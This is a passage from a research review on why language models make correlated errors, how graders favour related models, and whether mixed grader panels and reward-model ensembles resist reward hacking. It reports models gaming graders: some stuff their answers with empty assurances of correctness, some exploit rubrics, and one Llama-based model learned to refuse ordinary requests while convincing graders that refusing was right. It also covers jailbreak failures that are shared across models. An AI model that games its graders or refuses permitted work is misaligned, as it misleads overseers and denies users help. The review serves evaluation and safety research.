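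When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Given another prompt, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that two answers to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues had given as a reference the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some excess similarity remained, because pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs did. A later version of *Artificial Hivemind* states that the original reference is not a matched baseline.

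Neither team has a reliable set of human answers to compare with. People have likened time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a common human habit. Whatever the cause, rivers appeared in 90% of the original time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues examined and in 81% of a new set from 15 other models, so a developer who adds teachers for variety should expect many similar examples. Changing the prompt may be an easier remedy. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unusual metaphors, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

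### Why do the errors overlap?

The studies disagree about whether stronger models make more similar mistakes. Kim and Goel and their colleagues found that they do, while Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models' programs failed in more distinctive ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also found less similar errors in the strongest models. Across 62 tasks, the weaker models' error scores had an average correlation of 0.90, compared with only 0.12 for the two best models, Claude and Gemini. With so few tasks, the true value for Claude and Gemini could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, which is still far below 0.90.

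Wrong answer keys could explain part of why more accurate models agree more often when they are marked wrong on multiple-choice tests. If the key lists a wrong option as correct, accurate models are marked wrong for giving the same right answer. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong key and that two models' actual mistakes are independent. If each model is right 60% of the time, the two give the same answer on about 35% of the questions marked wrong for both. If each is right 95% of the time, this rises to about 87%, because most of the questions marked wrong for both are then ones with a wrong key.

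But wrong answer keys cannot explain the overlap in code. Nogueira and colleagues checked their tests against solutions written by people, and Chen kept only problems whose accepted solution passed the grader. Ambiguous questions do not fully explain it either. The contest problems had precise specifications, and Nogueira and colleagues excluded problems with more than one valid output, yet the programs still failed together.

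The format of a test can also create overlap. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together more often than their overall skill predicted. The strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters and depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in every order, there was at most a marginal pattern. This suggests that overlap on such tests comes mainly from general skill and question difficulty, and less from particular knowledge gaps that many models share.

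Difficulty seems to explain little of the trend with capability, however. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions.

Shared training text is the most natural explanation for shared false beliefs. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four developers the same questions about 300 writing systems. The models wrongly attributed features to the scripts in nearly the same directions and by similar amounts. They probably learned these errors from the same kinds of sources, but comparing finished models cannot separate the effects of shared text from those of similar training methods.

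*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that both of these causes, along with similar architectures, may explain why models make similar forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes later became known, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain this, but the method inflates the correlations. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two models that answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 even if they had nothing else in common. A smaller test by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, has the same problem. The differences between the models' ratings and a human rating had a correlation of about 0.65 for models from different companies, but any quirk in the human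 rating shifts all the models' errors together.

Some evidence suggests that training methods matter. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among models fine-tuned to follow instructions than among base models. They also found that using a quite different network design, Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. None of these studies isolated a single cause, so we don't know how much each contributes. The evidence still favours looking for models with different training data and methods over models that differ only in design.

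### Do safety failures overlap too?

The most direct evidence comes from *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), which tested seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 6,000 prompts. About 3.7% of the responses were harmful. If the models had failed independently, roughly 1,400 prompts would have produced a harmful response from at least one model, and almost certainly no prompt would have produced one from all seven. The actual counts were 509 and 18, so the models failed on the same prompts much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some of this overlap is expected, because nearly half of the prompts were not malicious and so were unlikely to produce harmful responses from any model.

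Even so, a second family would have helped. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave harmful responses and none of the four Llama and Qwen models did, so adding any one of those four to a Gemma-only set would have provided a safe response. This result is about answering prompts, though, and a model that gives a harmful answer may still recognise one when grading.

Changing only the random seed is unlikely to help as much as using models from different developers. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models trained with the same recipe had strongly correlated safety failures, whether or not they shared initial weights or data order.

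The evidence is less direct for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shah and Singh (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six models in 38 languages and found that sycophancy rose sharply in languages with little training data. Models can share this weakness without being sycophantic on the same prompts, but a developer working in such a language should not expect a different vendor's model to avoid it.

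Models that fail often enough must fail on some of the same items, even if they come from different developers. In one part of *PersistBench* (2026), a test of assistants that remember facts about their users, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast both failed every sycophancy item. Their all-wrong rate, the share of items that every model fails, is therefore 100%. The correlation between their errors is undefined because neither model passed any items. Adding GPT-5.2, which failed 58% of the items, lowers the all-wrong rate to 58%. GPT-5.2 helps because it is less sycophantic, and a model from another developer that also failed every item would not have lowered the rate.

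## Are graders from another model family fairer, and is a mixed panel better?

Graders from another family are usually fairer, because many graders overrate answers from models in their own family. Switching families greatly reduces this favouritism but doesn't remove most of the mistakes that graders from different families share. A mixed panel therefore helps less, and often does no better than its best member. The evidence comes from graders that score finished answers, before any model has been trained to raise those scores.

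### Why a grader overrates its relatives

One cause is shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company on the HELM leaderboard and simulated using it as a grader that approves any answer matching its own. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because they shared some of its wrong answers. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions it got wrong. The overrating was often worst for models from the grader's own company.

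For example, suppose the grader gets 80% of questions right and a weaker model gets 60% right, all of which the grader also gets right. Both are wrong on 20% of the questions. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the average for pairs of models on HELM, the grader also accepts wrong answers on 12% of the questions and scores the model at 72% instead of 60%. Two closely related Llama models in the same data agreed on 97% of their shared errors, and at that rate the score would be 79%. Replacing the related grader with an equally accurate, unrelated one therefore removes about 7 of the 19 points of inflation. The other 12 remain because the new grader also shares mistakes with the model.

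Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in written answers. Nine graders marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their true accuracy and their similarity to each grader on CAPA, the measure of shared mistakes described above. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

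Across all the models, the graders' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with how similar the model was to the grader. Some of this is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate graders and also deserve higher scores. Adjusting for each model's accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. Graders also favoured models from other families that made similar mistakes, so using a grader from a different family does not guarantee neutrality. Goel and colleagues caution that they did not show that similarity causes the higher scores, which would require making a model less similar to the grader without making it worse.

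### How large is the favouritism?

Favouritism is hard to measure because a grader may prefer a related model's answers simply for being better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had graders from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from the same four families to 194 prompts. No grader saw its own answers. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so every grader rated them that way. This difference in quality distorts a simple check of whether each grader prefers its own family's answers to everyone else's, which showed the Qwen grader favouring its relatives by 16 percentage points and the Yi grader not favouring its relatives at all.

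A better method is to hold the answers fixed and compare the graders. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons with the Qwen grader and 54.4% with the other three, a gain of 7.6 points from a related grader. Yi's answers gained the same amount, winning 49.7% with the Yi grader and 42.1% with the others. Gemma gained 8.4 points and Llama 3.4, and the average across the four families was 6.7. The effect stayed the same after adjusting for which answer people preferred, although the two human annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

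Familiar wording may explain much of this preference. On average, graders assigned about twice as much probability to each token of a relative's answer as to each token of another family's. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the estimated effect of being in the same family fell by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, because relatives' answers could be both easier to predict and better by the grader's criteria.

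Results for newer models are more mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient when grading models from their own families. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compared each grader's score for a response with the average score from two other companies' graders. Most of the favouritism came from Google's grader, while the effect for Anthropic's and OpenAI's graders was negligible or not statistically significant.

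Explicit scoring criteria do not reliably stop graders from favouring related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, calculated how much more graders over-credited related models than other models, as a ratio where 1 means no difference. GPT-5 had a ratio of 11.9 on programming problems, though this may partly reflect how rarely it over-credited other models. Seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen graders ranged from 0.94 to 1.41 on the same problems, and on health questions the two Llama graders marked related models more harshly than other models. Hiding the models' names also helps little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, graders favoured their own answers whether or not they were told which model had written them.

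Favouritism also does not always change the result of a comparison. *User as Code* (2026) used Gemini to grade several memory systems for AI assistants, then regraded every answer with Claude Opus 4.7 and got identical rankings. But all the systems used the same Gemini model to write their answers, so a preference for Gemini's style would have helped them all. The risk is greater when only some of the candidates are related to the grader. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, panels with one grader related to one of the candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

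### Preference leakage from teacher to student

A grader can also favour another company's model if that model was trained on data written by the grader or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of the base model Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had both GPT-4o and Gemini compare the two trained copies.

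The preference leakage score takes the win rate a teacher gives its own student, subtracts the average win rate that student gets from both teachers, and divides the result by that average. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. Later tests repeated this with other graders and data writers that were less closely related.

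| Relation between grader and data writer | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o writes the data and grades | 23.6% |
| Parent and child, different prompts | A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers writes the data, GPT-4o grades | 22.3% |
| Parent and child, same prompts | The same, with the original prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Same family and series | GPT-4o writes, GPT-4 Turbo grades | 8.9% |
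| Same family, older series | GPT-4o writes, GPT-3.5 Turbo grades | 2.8% |

The parent-and-child results matter most for choosing a grader. In these tests, the student and the model that wrote its training data were both Mistral models, so neither shared a base model with GPT-4o. GPT-4o still favoured the student almost as much as if GPT-4o had written the data itself. A developer who wants a neutral grader therefore has to check which models taught the candidates and which taught those teachers.

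The score also depends on which two teachers are compared. It was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 (−0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students), but between 16% and 28% for both pairings that included Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may both have been fair, or they may have had similar preferences. Either would give a score near zero, because the score only measures differences between two graders.

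Much of the leakage seems to come from style. The graders were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. For Llama and Gemini, it fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. It grew with the share of related data in the training set, with no clear safe level.

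The score also depends on how the student learns. It was 5.2% when the teachers picked the better answer in each pair instead of writing the answers. If the developer has to use a related grader, a set of human-labelled examples can help correct its scores. Correcting scores this way cut a measure of GPT-4's bias from 17.8 to 7.3, whereas telling the model to avoid the bias did not help.

### Two findings about panels

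*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the case for mixed panels. Its panel had three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). Each grader saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model was right. On three sets of questions, the panel agreed with human graders more often than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. On harder questions, the panel's errors also varied less across the models being graded, with a spread of 2.2 percentage points compared with up to 6.1 for single graders.

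However, GPT-4 was a weak baseline on this task. On one set of questions, its agreement with people was 0.627 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Adding an instruction not to overthink raised this to 0.725, compared with 0.763 for the panel.

Kohli found much less benefit from panels. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth only 2.18 effective votes, as mentioned earlier.

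The two studies are compatible because they compare panels with different things. Verga and colleagues mainly compared their panel with GPT-4, which was not a member, while Kohli focused on the panel's best member. The table compares each panel with its average and best members. The first three rows show kappa from Verga and colleagues, and the last shows accuracy from Kohli.

| Test | Average member | Best member | Panel |
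|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Language inference | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |

In every row the panel clearly beats its average member, because voting overrides mistakes that only one or two graders make. It beats the best member narrowly or not at all, because many graders share the remaining errors, and weaker members sometimes outvote the strongest. On three other tests in Kohli's study, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

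A developer needs trusted answers to find out which grader is best, and the best grader may differ from task to task. Qwen3-32B led on the first set of sentence pairs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on the second. Without trusted answers, a panel is a reasonable way to avoid picking a bad grader.

Choosing panel members from different families made little difference in Kohli's data. Pairs from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, versus 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the resulting panel of seven was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the original panel of nine.

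Stronger models still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test in which graders pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of the pairs, barely better than the best of the three models alone.

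Much weaker models did make different mistakes. The errors of small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of frontier models. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the larger panel was still less accurate than the three frontier models alone. The small models averaged only 66% accuracy, so they also added many errors.

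### Why cleverer voting recovers little

Kohli estimates that the panel would have been right on about 94% of the sentence pairs, instead of 72%, if the graders had made their mistakes independently. The estimate uses how much people disagreed about each pair to account for some pairs being harder than others. But pairs that people find easy can still be hard for models, so the estimate may miss some of the difficulty that the graders share.

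Kohli tried to close the gap with better voting rules. One gave more weight to the more accurate graders, but it raised accuracy only to 72.2%, even though it identified those graders using correct labels that a developer would not normally have. Another, the Dawid-Skene method, estimates each grader's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. It did worse than a plain majority, at 70.7%, probably because graders that make the same mistakes agree with each other and so look reliable. Across four tests, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap.

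On 51 of the 1,000 pairs (5.1%), all nine graders were wrong, so no voting rule could have gotten them right. On most of the other pairs that the majority got wrong, at least one grader was right, but which one varied from pair to pair. Giving each grader a fixed weight can't favor whichever one is right on a given pair. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that removing one cluster of similar graders would have corrected 104 of 319 wrong majority verdicts on RewardBench. But rules designed to use such patterns rarely beat a plain majority on new tasks.

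A panel can be more useful as a filter than as a vote. Kohli's nine graders all agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the rest. A developer who kept only unanimous verdicts would have far fewer errors but would discard two thirds of the data. About 9% of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong, compared with roughly 0.02% if the graders' errors were independent. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) found a similar trade-off when models predicted which version of a product would do better in a real test. Requiring unanimous votes from two different models made the predictions somewhat more reliable but left a prediction for only 21% of the tests.

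A second grader from another family can also help with some biases. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) added misleading cues to questions, such as a claim that an authority or most people preferred a wrong answer, and had a second model audit the first one's verdict. An auditor from the same family recovered only a fraction of the accuracy lost to these cues. The best auditor from another family depended on the bias, so a developer would have to test auditors on each bias.

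### Are the graders wrong, or are the questions unclear?

Language inference is a questionable test of graders because people often disagree about the right label. If 60 people out of 100 choose one label and 30 choose another, a grader that picks the second counts as completely wrong. If several graders pick it, they appear to share a blind spot, even though their reading of the sentence is reasonable. Kohli also chose equal numbers of sentence pairs with low, medium and high disagreement, so unclear pairs made up a large part of the test.

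Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that, measured against the majority label, 32 models were worth only about two independent votes. They also compared the models' votes with all 100 human labels, so that a panel split 60 to 30 would count as accurate if people were split that way too. By this measure, the 32 models matched the human distribution about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. Counting the disagreement makes the panel look somewhat better, but it still falls far short of 32 independent opinions.

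The problem persists on clearer questions. On 179 of Kohli's pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine graders were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, where the correct choice is fixed in advance, they were worth 1.99. The overlap is therefore real, although the language inference results probably overstate how often the graders are wrong.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a model specialised for applying scoring criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, so even a different kind of grader did not provide an independent check. But some of these errors may arise because human raters interpret the criteria in ways nobody wrote down, which would make every model look wrong in the same places.

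For a better panel, it makes more sense to choose members by their measured errors than by family. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. In every case they found a swap that raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and also made the panel's errors more diverse. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the ones they added ranked 15th or lower. They chose the swaps and measured the gains on the same items, so the gains on new items would probably be smaller.

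### A different supervisor can teach a student more

Graders also supply labels for training, and a grader that differs from its student can help even when it is less capable. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model learns from a smaller model's labels and can end up more accurate than its supervisor. Goel and colleagues tested 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. The supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy after training on the task. The students averaged 75.1% at the start and 82.5% after learning from the supervisors' labels.

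The students improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from their supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy, since a student has more to gain from a much more accurate supervisor. Adjusting for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, but it was still statistically significant.

To find out where the improvement came from, Goel and colleagues also trained a version of each student on the correct labels instead of the supervisor's. On test questions that this version got wrong but the supervisor got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time, so it had picked up some of the supervisor's knowledge that training on correct labels had not brought out. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the version trained on correct labels got right,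 the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it avoided many but not all of the supervisor's mistakes.

These results support choosing a supervisor with different strengths, but they are weaker evidence for choosing one just because it comes from another family. Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes were, which varied by task even for the same pair of models. They did not compare equally accurate supervisors from the student's family and from other families, and their models were small. A supervisor that differs from the student because it makes more random errors can teach it little, so a developer should first check that the supervisor correctly answers some of the questions the student gets wrong.

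## Does an output that fools one grader fool the others?

An output that fools one grader often fools the others, and training a model on the graders' scores makes this more likely. The model comes to produce more of whatever the graders overrate, and if they all overrate the same thing, combining their scores gives little protection. Combining graders from separate pretraining runs works better than combining graders built on one base model. But when researchers trained a model against graders from four model families at once, it still learned to fool them.

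### Why training is harder on graders than evaluation

In the panel studies described so far, the answers had not been adapted to the graders. Reinforcement learning does adapt them. The model in training writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely next time. Some answers score well because they are good and others because the grader overrates them, and the algorithm reinforces both. Raising the score through the grader's mistakes is called reward gaming, or reward hacking. A grader that overrates one answer in a thousand looks excellent in an evaluation, but training can make that rare kind of answer the model's usual one.

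Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed which mistakes survive when a developer averages several graders' scores. In a simple version of their model, each score is the answer's true quality plus two errors, one that all the graders share (c) and one that is the grader's own (u). The average score of J graders then has an error with variance

Var(c) + Var(u) / J.

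Adding graders shrinks only the second term.

The simplest way to search for high scores is to write many answers and keep the one that scores best. The graders tend to overrate the winner, and more so when there are more answers to choose from. The table shows by how many points the panel's average score overstates the winner's quality in a made-up case. All the answers are equally good, and each grader's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The graders share half of the variance in their errors, except in the last column.

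| Answers to choose from | One grader | Five graders | Unlimited graders | Five graders with no shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

A bigger panel helps in both rows, but searching through more answers can cancel the benefit. With 10,000 answers, even an unlimited panel overrates the winning answer by more than a single grader does with 100. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it can shift the model toward kinds of answers that the graders judge less reliably.

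Disagreement among graders can help a developer spot overrated answers, but only when the graders don't all make the same error. If five graders all score an answer two points too high, their scores are the same as if the answer deserved those two points. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. The developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as questions with known answers.

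They also tried this with real graders, using 32 answers that a small model wrote to each of 120 mathematics questions. At least one answer was right for about 37% of the questions. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from five graders gave a right answer for only 10% of the questions, about 3 percentage points more than using a typical single grader. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average.

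### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model is a grader that scores outputs, and reinforcement learning trains another model to raise that score. Developers usually train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a group of reward models is harder to fool than one. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising but true quality falls.

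Asking people to judge true quality throughout training would have been expensive, so Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead. They used it to label the data for much smaller reward models, then checked whether raising the small models' scores also raised the large model's score. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

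Each ensemble had five reward models built on the same pretrained Pythia model and trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final scoring layer. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The second and third rules are conservative, because an answer does well only if no model gives it a very low score.

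Using the conservative rules to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers led to no overoptimization. Final quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when some labels were wrong. The plain average did lead to overoptimization when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

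Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference data. Their experiment is also more informative about lineage because it varied the pretraining run. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The random seed set each copy's initial weights and determined which sample of the same web corpus it saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were replying helpfully to users, summarising Reddit posts, and writing summaries that agree with their source.

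On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on answers that one of them had picked as the best. Reward models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate such an answer, while those from other runs gave it significantly lower scores. Larger models showed the same gap.

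Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five that shared one run. In one test, each ensemble picked the best of many summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model scored that pick against a summary from the original model. The pick scored higher 90.0% of the time with separate pretraining runs, 87.3% with a shared run, and 85.3% with a typical single reward model.

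During reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores fell most often when training used a single reward model, less often with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and least often with ensembles whose members came from separate runs. But the larger model had learned from the same human preferences as the ensembles. PaLM 2, which had not seen those preferences, detected more reward gaming. A developer who checks the results with a grader trained on the same data may therefore miss some reward gaming.

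Some errors survived even with separate pretraining runs, because every member of the ensemble made them:

- On the helpfulness task, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50%. Lists made up only about 8% of the replies in the human data, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- On the Reddit task, summaries roughly doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. People had shown only a slight preference for length and copying.
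- On the factual task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. Separate pretraining runs made little difference here, probably because every reward model rewarded the same simple strategy.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble estimates uncertainty well on borderline cases but poorly on outputs unlike anything in its training data, where all its members may be wrong in the same direction. Reinforcement learning moves the model being trained towards such outputs.

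Their ensembles were still fairly uniform, since all the members had the same architecture, web corpus and human preference data. The experiment supports using separate pretraining runs, but it doesn't show whether models from more distant lineages would have given the lists low scores. The formula for combining scores seems to matter less. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of training and found that different ways of combining reward models performed similarly.

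### Training against graders from different families

More distant lineages may help, because a reward model's base model affects which answers it scores highly. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared how ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma scored one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to words about love and relationships. The difference remained when the preference data and fine-tuning were identical, and it also appeared in the base models. If a panel contained both kinds, a model in training would gain less from favouring either set of values.

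Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested directly whether using different model families prevents reward gaming in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems without giving it the right answers. A grader read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward depended on the probability it assigned to "Yes". At first the model graded itself. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer was right.

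Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the scores of four graders: the Qwen model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The model had found stock phrases that received high scores from most of the graders, even though the average used the logarithms of the probabilities, so a very low probability from one grader could have lowered the reward sharply.

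Giving the grader a few trusted answers worked much better. When the model graded itself but saw the correct answer in 1% of the grading prompts, the collapse largely disappeared, and at 10%, accuracy remained stable. This fits Afrin and Shihab's result that correcting a shared error requires outside evidence. But the experiment is a severe test of mixed panels, because the models were small, training continued long after a developer would normally stop, and one of the four graders was the model in training.

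Shared uncertainty can also do harm. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when graders were uncertain about the same thing, the model trained on their scores learned to refuse, and combining the graders into a jury did not prevent this.

Different graders are more useful for detecting that a model has gamed a weak grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. One grader scored its answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers by the same criteria, but its verdicts did not affect training.

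With the cheap model GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the reward rose steeply while the panel's scores soon levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to count as met. On medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% at the end. Most of what the trained model learned late in training therefore fooled GPT-4o-mini but none of the three stronger models. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training grader, the share rejected by all three stayed between 15% and 21%.

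The improvement probably comes more from the grader's quality than from its family. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that better graders were fooled less deeply across 12 combinations of grader and trained model, as were larger graders compared with smaller ones from the same family. Mahmoud and colleagues may also have made gpt-oss-120b look somewhat safer than it is. They chose it because it agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria, and the comparison would have missed any mistake it shared with the whole panel.

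The rubric also caused the three panel members to fail together. Mahmoud and colleagues asked them to compare medical answers from the original model and the model trained with gpt-oss-120b. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded including something, and only about 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Choosing graders from other model families cannot correct a fault in the instructions they all follow.

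### When the grader is a student of the checker

Sometimes training produces outputs that also fool a stronger model that took no part in it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used labels from gpt-oss-120b to train Qwen3 models as graders. They then trained other models on these graders' scores and had gpt-oss-120b judge the results. Nearly all the trained models eventually received top marks from their own graders, but only some also fooled gpt-oss-120b. The table shows how the results varied with the way the grader was trained. An agreement score of 100 is perfect.

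| How the Qwen3 grader learned | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did the trained models also fool gpt-oss-120b? |
|---|---|---|
| From its scores, without reasoning (14 billion parameters) | 87.8 | No |
| From its scores, with the grader's own reasoning (4 billion) | 85.1 | No |
| By imitating its written reasoning, then from its scores (4 billion) | 85.9 | Yes |

All three graders agreed with gpt-oss-120b to about the same extent on ordinary answers, but outputs that fooled a grader also fooled gpt-oss-120b only when that grader had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. A developer therefore can't use agreement on ordinary answers to tell whether two graders have the same weaknesses. As with preference leakage, the model a grader learned from mattered, even though Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b have different base models.

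The most successful of the trained models, built on Llama, learned to decline ordinary requests and to add text that persuaded graders this was right. It still fooled gpt-oss-120b when that grader was given different instructions. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred its outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in a creative writing test. Since gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, this is little evidence about whether the outputs would fool graders from other companies. But it shows the danger of training against a student of some model and then using that same model for the final check.

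### Why deliberate attacks transfer between models

Research on adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered to make a model misjudge them, helps explain why different models can have the same weaknesses. An adversarial example transfers if it also misleads a model it was not designed to fool. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify an image. Many of the altered images also misled networks with different initial weights or a different number of layers, and even networks trained on a separate set of images.

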